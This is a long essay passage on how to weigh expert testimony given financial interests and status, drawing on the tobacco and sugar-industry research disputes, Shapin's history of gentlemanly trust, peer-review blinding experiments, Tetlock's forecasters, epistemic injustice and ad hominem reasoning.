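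A smoker in 1958 who could not follow the algebra, by contrast, had to judge Fisher's denial on his word alone. Suppose, using invented numbers, that other experts had persuaded this smoker that the odds were 4 to 1 that cigarettes caused cancer. If the smoker took Fisher's denial at face value and treated it as four times as likely if cigarettes were harmless than if they caused cancer, the odds would fall to 1 to 1, and the smoker might see no reason to quit. If the smoker discounted the denial and treated it as only twice as likely, the odds would fall only to 2 to 1. Discounting could therefore have helped such a smoker.

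Fisher's reputation probably misled such people more than the omission of his consultancy did. The hereditary explanation became prominent largely because Fisher proposed it. It would have helped listeners to remember that he was an expert on statistics and genetics but had not studied lung cancer patients himself.

It is also unclear how much the money contributed to Fisher's error. *When Genius Errs* (Stolley, 1991) criticises him for drawing conclusions too early and being unwilling to examine all the available data. It suggests that his views may have been influenced by his consultancy, his personal and professional conflicts, and his own smoking. Fisher's letters express a hatred of public health campaigns, which he compared to wartime propaganda, and he might well have written them without being paid. Anyone who read his work could have noticed the data he neglected without knowing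 his motives.

### The Harvard review of sugar and fat

The tobacco and sugar industries are directly linked. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* (Kearns, Glantz and Schmidt, 2015) reports that the first scientific director of the Sugar Research Foundation, a trade body that funded science, went to work for the tobacco industry's research committee in 1954.

*Sugar Industry and Coronary Heart Disease Research* (Kearns, Schmidt and Glantz, 2016), a later paper by the same three researchers, used the foundation's internal documents to show that it had sponsored a review of research on diet and heart disease. Robert McGandy, Mark Hegsted and Fredrick Stare, nutrition scientists at Harvard, wrote the review, which the *New England Journal of Medicine* published in 1967 without disclosing the foundation's funding or role. The review singled out fat and cholesterol as the dietary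 causes of heart disease and played down the evidence against sugar. According to UCSF's *Sugar Papers Reveal Industry Role in Shifting National Heart Disease Focus*, the foundation paid the equivalent of $50,000 in 2016 dollars, set the review's objective, contributed articles and received drafts.

The public health historians Johns and Oppenheimer (2018) disputed this account in *Was there ever really a "sugar conspiracy"?* They accused the critics of overstating the comparison with tobacco and of failing to judge people by the standards of their own time. Journals did not then require authors to disclose funding, and food companies paid for research on both sides of the argument.

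Their best evidence is that Hegsted's group at Harvard had reached its view before the sugar industry paid it, and against the interest of an earlier sponsor. CUNY SPH's *Researchers challenge claims that sugar industry shifted blame to fat* (2018) explains that the group had just finished a study, funded by the dairy industry, in which saturated fat raised cholesterol and sugar had little effect. The result dismayed the dairy industry. The sugar industry heard about it afterwards and paid the group to review the literature and elaborate on its theories.

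Kearns, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) replied in *The sugar industry's influence on policy* that this was irrelevant to their charge. They had compared the review's treatment of sugar studies with its treatment of fat studies and found a double standard. Johns and Oppenheimer answered that reviews of that era normally mixed published findings with their authors' opinions. They accused their critics of a double standard for describing every contact with the sugar industry in detail while ignoring the dairy money. They also said that nobody had shown the review would have been different without the sugar industry's support.

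That last point is hard to answer, because we would expect an uneven review both from scientists who wanted to please a sponsor and from scientists who had just completed a study that pointed the same way. Kearns and colleagues might say that the cause doesn't matter. The Verge quotes the UCSF researchers as saying that they didn't focus on motives, which they called unobservable. That is reasonable for a reader who only wants to know whether to trust the review's treatment of sugar. But then the evidence of bias is the uneven treatment of the studies, and the payment adds little to it.

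Dairy money is also weaker evidence of independence than it first appears. It suggests that Hegsted's group would not change an experimental result to suit a sponsor, but not that they read other people's studies impartially. *The sugar industry's efforts to manipulate research on fluoride effectiveness and toxicity* reports that the sugar industry had funded Stare since 1944, more than 20 years before the review. The early grants were for work on tooth decay, but they make it harder to argue that the Harvard department formed its opinions without any sugar money.

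If the foundation paid for the review because it already knew what the group thought, readers could learn little about sugar from the review that was not already in the group's earlier publications. A reader could accept everything Johns and Oppenheimer say about the scientists' honesty and still not count the review as a second, independent opinion.

Johns and Oppenheimer have the better case on the review's influence. Kearns and colleagues said they had never concluded that the review meaningfully shaped diet policy. But Stanton Glantz, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, had told a reporter that the review delayed a scientific consensus on sugar and heart disease "for decades" (Scientific American, *Sugar Industry Secretly Paid for Favorable Harvard Research*). By the time of the review, the American Heart Association had advised Americans to eat less saturated fat, and the theory that sugar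 caused heart disease had little support.

The best evidence against the sugar industry comes from a different study. In *Sugar industry sponsorship of germ-free rodent studies linking sucrose to hyperlipidemia*, Kearns and colleagues report that in 1970 the foundation stopped funding animal research and withheld the results, which suggested that sugar might raise blood fats and might be linked to bladder cancer. The foundation never published the data. This charge doesn't depend on anyone's motives or on 1960s disclosure standards, and it holds even if the scientists already shared the industry's view. The results were preliminary, though, so publishing them might not have changed much.

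### Can an interest explain an error?

Scientists also haven't settled who was right about sugar, so a historian who says that money caused the Harvard scientists' mistake has to assume they made one. *Fat, Sugar, Whole Grains and Heart Disease* judges that the early case against sugar was weak, but that researchers have since come to think saturated fat matters less and sugar matters more.

In *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976), the sociologist David Bloor argued that historians should explain true and false beliefs by the same kinds of cause, even when they know which beliefs were true. This is his symmetry principle. Historians often say that evidence persuaded the scientists who turned out to be right, while money, politics or vanity swayed those who turned out to be wrong. Bloor thought that these historians were choosing which causes to look for based on who is now considered right.

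The principle implies that an interest alone can't show a belief to be false, though not that all beliefs are equally true. The smoking dispute supports this. Fisher had a stake in denying the danger, but his opponents had stakes too. Cornfield's co-authors included Ernst Wynder, who had made his name with one of the 1950 studies, and Cuyler Hammond, who worked for the American Cancer Society. If having a stake proved a person wrong, both sides would have been wrong about whether smoking causes lung cancer, but one of them had to be right.

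Anyone who looks only for interests can also miss other reasons for error. Ernest Kennaway, a British cancer researcher, linked lung cancer to cigarettes in work he began in the 1930s. Berridge, in *Medicine and the Public*, attributes the work's small effect to the low standing of statistical arguments in medicine at the time.

Historians of the tobacco industry have a strong reply, because they relied on evidence that companies privately accepted a danger and publicly denied it, not merely on the fact that the companies sold cigarettes. The scientists who warned about smoking believed what they said. The two sides' statements therefore had different causes, and a historian who described them in the same way would leave out the most important fact. Historians also have a practical reason to study how an industry delays the acceptance of a truth, since people die during the delay.

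This works where such documents exist. Elsewhere, historians may call doubt "manufactured" when they have shown only that somebody paid the doubters. *Tensions in agnotology* (2015) argues that scholars of industry-made ignorance hold unstated commitments about how science ought to work that conflict with their claim to be describing how ignorance arises. To distinguish manufactured doubt from ordinary doubt, a historian needs some basis for judging how much doubt the evidence justified at the time. Cornfield's calculation provides one for smoking after 1959, but nobody has an equally decisive calculation for sugar in 1967.

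A listener can accept Bloor's principle and still discount testimony, because the principle is about how to explain claims, not how much to believe them. Knowing why a person made a claim can be a good reason to stop relying on it without being a reason to believe the opposite.

### Historians as paid witnesses

Historians have also been interested experts, hired by cigarette companies to testify when sick smokers sued. Proctor's *Everyone Knew but No One Had Proof* (2006) describes the two claims these witnesses supported. One was that the public had long known cigarettes were dangerous, so smokers had only themselves to blame. The other was that doctors had honest doubts well after the 1950s, so the companies had acted responsibly when they said there was no proof. Both claims excuse the companies, and they are compatible because the public may believe something that specialists still dispute.

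The second claim looks much like the history that Johns and Oppenheimer recommend, which judges people by the standards of their own time. A historian could sincerely hold it and support it with real medical articles from the 1950s, but it largely left out the industry's own conduct. Proctor complained that the industry's witnesses emphasised the good science it had funded and ignored its part in spreading doubt. In a 2006 review of their testimony, the historian Louis Kyriakoudes similarly criticised them for relying on newspapers and opinion polls to show what the public knew, while paying little attention to the advertising and public denials through which the industry had tried to persuade people otherwise.

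Some colleagues objected to the work itself. Proctor had asked in the title of a 2004 article in *The Lancet* whether medical historians should be working for the tobacco industry. David Rothman worried more broadly, in *Serving Clio and Client* (2003), that court testimony for either side leaves no room for the qualifications and competing interpretations that make history worth doing. Proctor had himself testified for smokers as a paid expert, so he could not consistently treat a fee as proof of bad history.

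The historians who worked for the companies could argue that courts need expert evidence from both sides, and that a defendant's unpopularity doesn't make its witness wrong. These points are fair, but they don't answer Kyriakoudes, who criticised the choice of sources. Lawyers had asked a narrow question about what people could have read in the newspapers, and an accurate answer still gave jurors a misleading picture. Jurors who knew about the fee could trust the answer less, but they couldn't infer from the fee what was in the companies' files, so they needed a witness who had read those files.

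James Enstrom, an epidemiologist whose study of passive smoking had some tobacco industry funding, accused a critic of having a conflict of interest too. In *Defending legitimate epidemiologic research*, he complained that Jonathan Samet had not disclosed his conflict, which was that he had testified against the industry in Minnesota in 1998. Enstrom had an obvious reason to complain, but he was right that testifying for one side can give an expert a stake. Johns was also asked about his interests. In *Science AMA Series*, a public question session, a reader asked whether the sugar industry had ever funded him. He said that it had not, and that his only contact with it was an email from a representative after his article appeared.

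## Does high status make a witness more reliable?

High status usually gives listeners a reason to believe an expert more, whereas a financial interest gives them a reason to believe the expert less. Fisher's eminence made his testimony more credible in the smoking dispute. People once justified trusting men of high rank by arguing that a man of independent means needed nobody's money and so had no reason to lie. The historian Steven Shapin studied that argument in *A Social History of Truth* (1994), which examines how scientists in seventeenth-century England, then called natural philosophers, decided whose reports to accept.

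### A gentleman's word

The Royal Society of London chose the motto *Nullius in verba*, often translated as "on no man's word", but its members couldn't check most of what they heard. Nobody in London could make a laboratory as cold as the Arctic, for example. *A Social History of Truth* identifies seven maxims for judging such reports. Testimony deserved belief if it was plausible, consistent or immediate, if it came from several witnesses or a skilled source, if its manner inspired confidence, or if the witness was known for integrity and disinterestedness. Keith Thomas, who reviewed the book for the London Review of Books, explains that everyone agreed integrity and disinterestedness counted in a witness's favour, but the other maxims were open to dispute, since several witnesses might share a popular error and a consistent story might be a rehearsed lie.

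Shapin argues that the English looked for these qualities in gentlemen. They thought merchants lied for profit, and that servants, the poor and women depended too much on other people to speak freely. Gentlemen lived on rents. In 1600 there were about 16,000 of them in a population of four million, and even the poorest gentleman had about 30 times a labourer's income. Calling a gentleman a liar could lead to a duel.

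Robert Boyle, the leading English experimenter of the period, was a younger son of the Earl of Cork and immensely rich. He also applied the argument to himself. He turned down a position in the Church and thought his defences of Christianity were more credible because they came from a layman.

The argument has some force, since Boyle had nothing to sell. But a private income removes only financial conflicts of interest and perhaps some career ones. A gentleman could still have a reputation to protect, or a religious or scientific cause to advance. The threat of a duel could also deter people from pointing out his errors. Shapin writes that other members of the scientific community almost never contradicted a gentleman-philosopher's factual testimony in public. If so, nobody was keeping the record of mistakes needed to judge whether gentlemen deserved to be believed.

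### Icebergs, divers and a comet

Boyle's handling of conflicting reports is the main evidence for Shapin's view. Travellers described icebergs that stood higher out of the water than Boyle's experiments on floating ice seemed to allow. Boyle accepted both the experiments and the reports, and suggested that the icebergs might be resting on the seabed, contain large pockets of air, or be floating in very cold or very salty water.

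Boyle was less accommodating to some deep-sea divers who said they felt no extra weight underwater, which seemed to contradict the principle that water presses on whatever is in it. He preferred the evidence of a mathematician who had lowered pewter bottles into the sea and found their sides squeezed in when they came up. In Shapin's interpretation, Boyle explained away the conflict in the travellers' case because they had a gentleman's authority, and rejected the divers' testimony because the divers lacked it.

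Thomas replies that Boyle was right to set the divers' testimony aside and gave perfectly plausible reasons for doing so. The philosopher Bogen (1996) adds that a submerged bottle may simply have seemed a better instrument than a submerged person. The divers may also have described their sensations honestly. Water presses on a body evenly from all sides, so a diver may not feel it as a weight. In that case the divers' sensations were a poor guide to the physics, and a diver of higher rank would have felt the same.

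Bogen has a similar objection to a third case, a dispute in the 1660s between the astronomers Hevelius and Auzout over a comet's path. Shapin attributes the Royal Society's tact in the dispute to the rules of polite conversation and to its wish to keep both men's data and goodwill. Bogen points out that if later observers had seen the same comet as Hevelius, his path would have required it to move in a physically improbable way. There was therefore a reason besides tact to suggest that there had been two comets.

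The historians Schuster and Taylor attacked the thesis more broadly in their *Review Essay on Shapin, Social History of Truth* (1997). In *Schuster and Taylor vs Shapin on the 'Origin of Modern Science'* (2020), Schuster restates the case that Boyle accepted reports that suited his theory of matter, rejected those that didn't, and used politeness mostly to explain these decisions. He also asks which gentlemen a listener was supposed to believe, since gentlemen disagreed about church government, the constitution and natural philosophy.

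Schuster gives an example from the Royal Society's meetings. In 1679 Robert Hooke melted copper and tin together and showed that the mixture was denser than the average of the two metals. He took this as proof that particles of one metal had entered gaps in the other. A later mixture of tin and lead came out less dense than his theory required. Hooke replied that the result challenged "the invention of Archimedes", meaning that it had to be wrong, and the other members accepted this. Hooke had long been the Society's paid curator of experiments, so the members had accepted an employee's theory over a result they had helped to produce.

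These criticisms work best against the claim that rank decided which facts Boyle's circle accepted. Shapin's stated claim was weaker. Thomas notes that Shapin described the new science as only "partly" the result of bringing gentlemanly conversation into philosophy, and Shapin's own list of maxims includes plausibility and skill. But if rank was only one consideration among several, the three cases can't show how much it mattered, because each decision also had a physical reason.

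Rank was also a poor guide to character, because dishonest people could pass as gentlemen. Wintroub (2019), in *The pharmakon of 'If'*, points out that the courtesy books that praised gentlemen's honesty also taught readers how to imitate them, and that Boyle's noble ancestry was fictitious.

Thomas thinks the chapter on Boyle's paid assistants is the best. They made the apparatus, ran many of the experiments and sometimes wrote the reports, but only two of those who worked in his London laboratory are known by name. Readers who trusted these reports because of Boyle's rank were therefore partly trusting employees, whose word they were supposed to doubt.

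### From honour to institutions

Few people now treat owning land as a reason to believe a chemist. The American sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic account of what replaced the gentleman's honour as a reason for trust. In a 1942 essay he listed disinterestedness among the norms of science, along with universalism, the rule that scientists should judge a claim without regard to who made it. He thought fraud was rare because scientists answer to colleagues who can check their work, not because they are unusually selfless. If he was right, an ambitious scientist with a salary can be as reliable as a rich amateur, provided that rivals can repeat the experiment.

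In *The Scientific Life* (2008), Shapin argued that scientists in industry were no less honest than those in universities, though many academics assumed that this system did not extend to industry. Corporate laboratories often gave researchers considerable freedom, and professors had pressures of their own. Some of Shapin's evidence comes from the managers of industrial laboratories, who had an interest in describing them favourably. But even if he is right about honesty, company research could still be less reliable than other research, as the drug trials showed.

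Merton himself described a way scientists depart from universalism. In 1968 he argued that eminent scientists get too much credit and unknown scientists too little for work of similar quality. He called this the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have. He thought it unfair to individuals but possibly useful to science, because nobody can read everything and a famous name draws attention to work that is probably good. *Factors affecting time to publication in information science* reports that he reasoned that judgements of an eminent scientist's earlier work help to validate the new work.

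### One manuscript with two names

*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) reports a large experiment on whether famous researchers get more credit for the same work. Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002, wrote a finance paper with Sabiou Inoua, a junior researcher at the same university. Smith's work had about 54,000 citations, compared with 42 for Inoua's. A journal editor invited more than 3,300 researchers to review the paper. Some reviewers saw only Smith's name on the manuscript, some saw only Inoua's, and some saw no name. The figures below come from the 313 reviewers whose invitations named neither author, so the name could not have affected who agreed to take part.

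| Name on the manuscript | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vernon Smith | 23% | 19% | 38% | 21% |
| None | 48% | 28% | 22% | 2% |
| Sabiou Inoua | 65% | 25% | 8% | 2% |

Reviewers' odds of recommending something better than rejection were about 6.5 times as high when they saw Smith's name as when they saw Inoua's. Those who saw Smith's name also agreed more strongly that the data supported the conclusions, even though they could check this for themselves. They probably weren't trying to flatter Smith, because he would never learn who wrote which report. Huber and his colleagues attribute the result to a halo effect, in which a good impression of a person spreads to things the observer hasn't yet judged.

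Those who replied to the review invitation were also more likely to agree when it named Smith (38.5%) than when it named Inoua (28.5%). Reviewers who agreed knowing the paper was Inoua's judged it less harshly than those who learned his name later. This offset part of the penalty, and the remaining difference from anonymous review was no longer statistically significant, but Smith's advantage remained.

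The experiment used one manuscript in one field. Reviewers may have guessed from the names that the two men had different ethnic backgrounds, and the design can't separate the effect of that guess from the effect of fame. No one knows how good the paper was, so we can't tell from the results which group of reviewers judged it correctly.

### Other tests of review

Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, ran an experiment on real submissions to a computer science conference. They randomly split the reviewers into a single-blind group, who could see authors' names and employers, and a double-blind group, who could not. Each paper got two reviewers from each group. Seeing a famous author's name multiplied the odds of a favourable review by 1.63, which would raise a 50% chance to 62%. The multiplier was 1.58 for a top university and 2.10 for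 a top company. Although Tomkins and Heavlin worked at Google, the three researchers recommended that the conference consider hiding affiliations, which would, if anything, have reduced large companies' advantage.

The reviewers were assigned to groups at random, but they then bid for the papers they wanted to read, so a single-blind reviewer might have chosen a paper because he already admired its author. *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* (2019) argues that the statistical test used in this study can also produce too many false findings of bias, for instance when the measure of a paper's quality contains errors. The effect may therefore be smaller than reported.

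Tomkins and colleagues also review earlier experiments. In the best known, from 1982, Peters and Ceci resubmitted 12 published psychology papers to the journals that had printed them, with invented authors at obscure institutions. Reviewers or editors recognised three. The journals rejected eight of the other nine, often for serious flaws in method. But reviewers often disagree, and a fresh set might have rejected many of these papers under the original names too. Okike and colleagues avoided this problem in 2016 by sending reviewers for an orthopaedics journal the same invented study, with or without its authors' names. Reviewers who saw the names, which belonged to two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons, were more favourable.

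Not every test found that high-status authors benefit when reviewers know who they are. When the *American Economic Review* assigned 1,498 papers at random to single-blind or double-blind review in the late 1980s, the economist Rebecca Blank found no significant difference for authors at the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked institutions. Authors at mid-ranked institutions did better when reviewers knew their names. *Does Double Blind Peer Review Reduce Bias* (Information Matters, 2022) reports on 5,027 papers submitted to a leading AI conference, which began hiding authors' names in 2018. Ratings then fell moderately for the most-cited third of research groups but did not rise for the least-cited third, and the effect seemed too small to change acceptance rates much.

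Fame therefore seems to raise reviewers' opinions in many settings, but the effect was much larger for one Nobel laureate than for prestigious authors in general.

### Is a reviewer wrong to use the name?

A famous author's papers may be better on average. If so, a reviewer who takes the name into account is using evidence, just as a doctor uses a patient's age. The difference between the reviews under Smith's name and those under Inoua's doesn't by itself prove that anyone reasoned badly.

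Even a useful name can mislead if several people count it. Suppose that a name deserves a likelihood ratio of 2, because this author's papers are more often sound than others'. Two reviewers read a new paper and each finds it slightly weak, which deserves a ratio of 1/2. If the odds that the paper was sound were even at the start, they should now be

1 × 2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/2

or a probability of 33%. Now suppose that both reviewers saw the name and allowed for it, so each sends in a neutral report with a ratio of 1. An editor who doesn't realise this and allows for the name again will reach odds of 2 to 1, or 67%. These numbers are invented, but they show how three people who each make a reasonable allowance for reputation can together turn a probable rejection into a probable acceptance. Hiding the name from reviewers would let the editor count it once.

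In a field experiment, Tim Pleskac and three colleagues tested whether authors' names help reviewers. They had reviewers rate 530 submissions to a psychology conference both with and without the names. *Blinded versus Unblinded Review* (2025) reports that the two kinds of rating predicted about equally well which submissions would later be published and how highly judges would rate a subset of the posters. If names carried much information that reviewers couldn't get from the submission, the ratings made with names should have predicted better. Editors or reviewers at some of the journals that later published the work probably knew the names too, which should have further favoured the ratings made with names.

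Reviewers disagreed so much that only 40% of the top-rated submissions were the same under blinded and unblinded review. Pleskac told UKSG's *Blinded versus unblinded review* (2025) that this variation between reviewers was by far the biggest effect the team measured. With that much variation, the study could have missed a small benefit from showing reviewers the authors' names.

Its result also applies only to readers who can judge the work. Even a weak sign of a surgeon's competence is useful to a patient who can't follow a paper on heart surgery.

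Hiding authors' names keeps reviewers from assessing conflicts of interest, which was one of the American Economic Association's reasons for ending double-blind review in 2011. Reviewers who don't know that a laureate wrote a paper can't defer to the laureate's status, but they also can't notice that the laureate consults for the company whose product the paper praises. The conflict then goes undetected unless the editor checks for it separately.

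### Famous forecasters

Rank is more informative when people earn it by being right about the kind of question at hand. Political forecasting shows what can happen when they earn it in other ways. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years collecting thousands of predictions from hundreds of experts, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment* that experts divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position after the next election. Tetlock then compared their answers with what happened.

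Tetlock's main result, he told Knowledge at Wharton in *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, was that political experts were seriously overconfident. Menand's *Everybody's an Expert* quotes his finding that experts in demand "were more overconfident than their colleagues who eked out existences far from the limelight". But Tetlock's book gives more weight to styles of thinking than to fame. People who explained everything by one big idea did worse than those who drew on many. CNN Money's *Ditch the 'Experts'* (2006) therefore overstates the role of fame when it calls it the one consistent difference between better and worse forecasters.

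In The Jerusalem Post's *The problem with punditry*, Tetlock wrote that the evidence was closer to the sceptics' view that the media care more about pleasing their audience than about accuracy. The hopeful view was that competition among newspapers and broadcasters would weed out bad forecasters. Producers like confident guests, and more confident forecasters tended to be less accurate. Producers may have chosen people who were already overconfident, much as a sponsor can choose experts who already agree with it, so fame itself may not have made anyone a worse forecaster.

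A listener who knows how overconfident a pundit is can correct for it. If events the pundit calls 90% likely happen 70% of the time, the listener should treat them as about 70% likely.

Academic rank didn't help much either. Tetlock saw no reason to think that contributors to top journals were better than journalists or attentive newspaper readers at interpreting new political situations. They had earned their rank by publishing research, and scholarly journals seldom track whether their authors' predictions come true. His later work on forecasting tournaments showed that researchers can identify talented forecasters by scoring many forecasts. A high rank in such a tournament reflects a record of accuracy, unlike a television contract, which mostly reflects what producers like.

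### Believing someone too little

Low status can mislead listeners as badly as high status. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls one form of this "testimonial injustice", which occurs when prejudice makes a hearer give a speaker less credibility than the speaker deserves. Her central example is the trial in the novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, in which a white jury disbelieves Tom Robinson, a black man, although his disabled arm makes the charge against him very implausible. An innocent mistake about how much a speaker knows doesn't count, even if it harms the speaker.

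By that definition, Inoua's reviewers may not have done him an injustice, because they may have relied on a sensible guess about inexperienced authors. The evidence on prejudice is less consistent than the evidence on fame. In Pleskac's experiment, reviewers who saw names were harder on Asian first authors than on white ones, but hiding names did not help women. Tomkins and colleagues estimated that seeing a woman's name among the authors lowered the odds of a good review by 22%. This effect was not statistically significant in their own data, but it was when they combined several studies.

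Fricker focused on people who get too little credibility, and did not think that giving someone too much was normally the same kind of injustice. She argued that credibility isn't scarce, so believing one person more doesn't require believing another less. The philosopher José Medina objects that hearers judge speakers by comparing them with one another. His point is strongest where places are limited, since a conference that accepts a weak paper because of its author's name may have to turn away a better one.

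People in seventeenth-century England justified some of their prejudices about whom to believe with the same reasoning that people now apply to conflicts of interest. A servant might well say what his master wanted to hear, so listeners had good reason to be cautious. But they extended the argument to women and the poor as groups, whether or not a particular speaker had anything to gain, and rarely applied it to a gentleman's loyalty to his church or his theory. If listeners look for dependence only in people they already distrust, they can end up discounting testimony for the speaker's low status instead of the speaker's interest.

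Fricker proposes that hearers notice where prejudice may be affecting them and raise their estimate of the speaker's credibility to compensate. If a witness deserves a likelihood ratio of 4 and prejudice has reduced it to 1.5, the hearer should restore it to 4. But a hearer who doesn't know the right figure may correct too little or too much.

Evidence about the claim itself can sometimes make the correction unnecessary. When the Delft draper Antoni van Leeuwenhoek reported vast numbers of tiny animals in pond water, he named eight respected local people to support him, mostly clergymen and lawyers with no technical expertise. They could vouch for his respectability, but not for his interpretation of what he saw through his microscope. In 1677 Hooke managed to see such animals himself and showed them to other members of the Royal Society, who then had much less need to judge Leeuwenhoek's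 character.

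## Is it a fallacy to judge a claim by who makes it?

Until Hooke saw the tiny animals for himself, Leeuwenhoek's character was one of the few things the Royal Society could use to judge his report. Yet many logic textbooks seem to rule out questions about a speaker's character or motives. An *argumentum ad hominem*, Latin for an argument directed at the person, answers a claim by attacking whoever made it. Hitchcock explains in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy* that the textbooks treat this as a fallacy, a common and deceptive mistake in reasoning, and that they count accusing a speaker of a selfish motive as one form of it. If they are right, discounting a paid expert's testimony is a mistake no matter how often paid experts are wrong.

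In the seventeenth century, arguing ad hominem meant drawing consequences from what an opponent had already conceded, which is a fair way to argue. According to Hitchcock, introductory logic books began to use the phrase for personal attacks only in the late nineteenth century.

### An argument or a person's word

Textbooks call it a fallacy to judge a claim by who makes it, and in some cases they are right. Krabbe and Walton (1993), in *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!*, describe a mother who tells her son not to smoke because it is bad for his health. He replies that she smokes. If he concludes that smoking is harmless, he has made a mistake, because whether she smokes doesn't affect whether smoking is harmful.

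Testimony is different, because its only support may be the speaker's word. Suppose a witness says she saw the defendant run out of a shop. The jurors can't inspect what she saw, so they may reasonably ask whether she has a grudge against him. If she does, she might have said the same thing without seeing him, so they have less reason to believe her. Walton (2012), in *Personal attack in argumentation*, holds that ad hominem arguments aren't always fallacious, because character and motives are sometimes relevant to the issue. *Is there an argumentum ad hominem fallacy?* adds that a listener who doubts a claim made only on the speaker's word is responding to a statement, not an argument.

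Expert claims usually mix argument with testimony. In another of Krabbe and Walton's cases, Wilma argues that reports on acid rain greatly exaggerate the problem and that the cost of acting would be prohibitive. Bob points out that she is on the board of a coal company and says her argument should not be taken at face value. Krabbe and Walton think this is a reasonable reply, especially if she had kept quiet about the company. Her seat on the board doesn't show that the reports are accurate, but it gives Bob less reason to accept her description of them without reading them himself.

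Wilma would have been open to attack whichever side she took. If she had called acid rain a serious problem, a critic could have said that she was helping to cause it. If such objections ended the discussion, people who work in an industry could never take part in a debate about it. Krabbe and Walton conclude that Bob's objection shifts the burden of proof to Wilma but must leave her a way to meet it, such as citing an independent investigation. They consider it always fallacious, in a discussion meant to resolve a disagreement, to "poison the well" by claiming that a person is so biased that nothing they say can ever be trusted. That would exclude the person from the discussion, while Bob only gave less weight to what Wilma said.

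Hitchcock goes further and denies that there is an ad hominem fallacy at all, because hardly anyone makes the crude mistake that textbooks describe. He agrees that a bias can't prove a position wrong, but thinks that people who allege bias are usually just telling others to be careful. In one of his examples, Howard Barker, a Canadian government scientist, showed a slide at a public talk in 2005 claiming that almost all criticism of climate predictions had the backing of people with much to lose from a change in policy. Hitchcock later suggested to Barker that such remarks are warnings to examine an argument closely, and Barker agreed. But when someone at the talk had asked him what to conclude, Barker had gone well beyond a warning and said that the critics were not motivated by a scientific interest in the truth.

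A listener can be misled without explicitly inferring from a speaker's bias that the speaker's claim is false. In *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony*, Yap argues that unconscious bias can make a personal attack seem effective even to people who recognise that it is irrelevant.

### When the argument replaces the speaker

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, uses probability in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007) to explain why a good argument makes its author less important. He imagines a famous geologist and a delinquent fourteen-year-old who each make a surprising claim about rocks. If neither gives reasons, it is sensible to believe the geologist more. If both present full technical cases that are equally good, and the references check out, the geologist has at most a minor advantage to a listener who can follow them. By contrast, when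 two physicists have the same credentials, it still matters a great deal which of them has the better argument.

He explains the difference with a garden sprinkler. The sprinkler runs for 10% of the night, and while it is running there is a 90% chance that the pavement is slippery. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of slippery pavement at 9%. If they learn that the sprinkler is on, they should raise it to 90%, and knowing that it is night no longer affects the estimate. Knowledge of the sprinkler "screens off" the time of day, because the time affects the pavement only through the sprinkler.

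Yudkowsky thinks that expert opinion is related to truth in a similar way:

truth → quality of the argument → expert's belief

A true claim tends to have good arguments in its favour, and experts come to believe it because of them. An expert's belief is then evidence of truth only because it is evidence that a good argument exists. For a listener who already has the argument,

P(true | argument and expert's belief) = P(true | argument)

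Cornfield's reply to Fisher, which never needed to mention the tobacco consultancy, is an example.

The equation assumes that the listener has the whole argument and can judge it. Yudkowsky admits that nobody can completely eliminate reliance on authority. A better expert is more likely to know of counterevidence that the argument omits, and may judge a step by intuitions that took 30 years to acquire. Yudkowsky would therefore trust a statement about probability slightly more from the physicist E. T. Jaynes than from himself. But when he found a small error in one of Jaynes's books, he gave the algebra more weight than Jaynes's authority.

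Readers also depend on other people for data. A doctor who understands every line of a paper on a drug trial normally hasn't seen the patients' records, and has to trust the people who collected them.

Even a very able listener should consider a speaker's interest if it affected what the speaker left out. Another of Yudkowsky's examples illustrates this, although he uses it only to explain the direction of the arrows in his diagrams. The numbers on two rolled dice are independent, but if you know that they add up to 7 and that one is a 6, you can infer that the other is a 1. The persuasiveness of a sponsored report is a little like the total, because it depends partly on whether the claim is true and partly on how hard the sponsor searched for favourable evidence. A reader who learns that the sponsor ran 20 trials and published the best one should attribute more of the report's persuasiveness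 to the search and less to the truth of the claim. How much less depends on what the sponsor was able to leave out.

### What a novice can use

People who can't judge an argument have to judge the experts instead. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* agrees that it is very unpromising for novices to try to settle the question themselves, since experts have training that they lack. Goldman's five kinds of evidence are meant for this situation. The Parliament of Australia's guide for policymakers, *Expertise and public policy*, presents a very similar set as questions. Some of these kinds of evidence are much easier for a layperson to use than others.

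Most of the premises in an expert's argument are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice can't tell whether they are true. The novice also can't tell how strongly they support the conclusion. But if one expert in a debate answers every objection and the other doesn't, the first probably knows more. Muskie didn't need to know any toxicology to notice that Kehoe avoided a question three times. Quick and confident answers are much weaker evidence of expertise, because a lawyer can coach a witness to give them.

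Anyone can count how many experts agree, but the count is little evidence if the experts simply follow one another. Goldman would not advise a novice to side with creationists if they outnumbered evolutionary biologists. Near-unanimity among scientists who criticise one another's work is stronger evidence, but a modest majority may not be. Novices can also rarely find out how each expert reached an opinion.

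Appraisals and credentials are easy to check, but Goldman treats them as another form of agreement among experts. A university gives a degree to students who have mastered what its staff consider fundamental, so if the staff are wrong about the fundamentals, the degree shows only that the student learned the same errors. Credentials help a patient avoid a quack, but they would have been little help in choosing between Kehoe and Patterson, because both were established scientists.

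Goldman thinks a novice with nothing else to go on should prefer an expert with no known bias to one with a clear bias. He cites a 1999 study by Friedberg and colleagues of economic analyses of new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of the analyses sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A layperson can easily use this kind of evidence, at least when the experts disclose their interests. But often both experts have an interest. A whole field may also share a bias, for example if its members exaggerate the strength of their evidence to outsiders to attract funding. Then there may be no unbiased expert to prefer, and a novice will have trouble noticing the problem. An interest is also better evidence of which way an expert might err than of whether the expert has erred.

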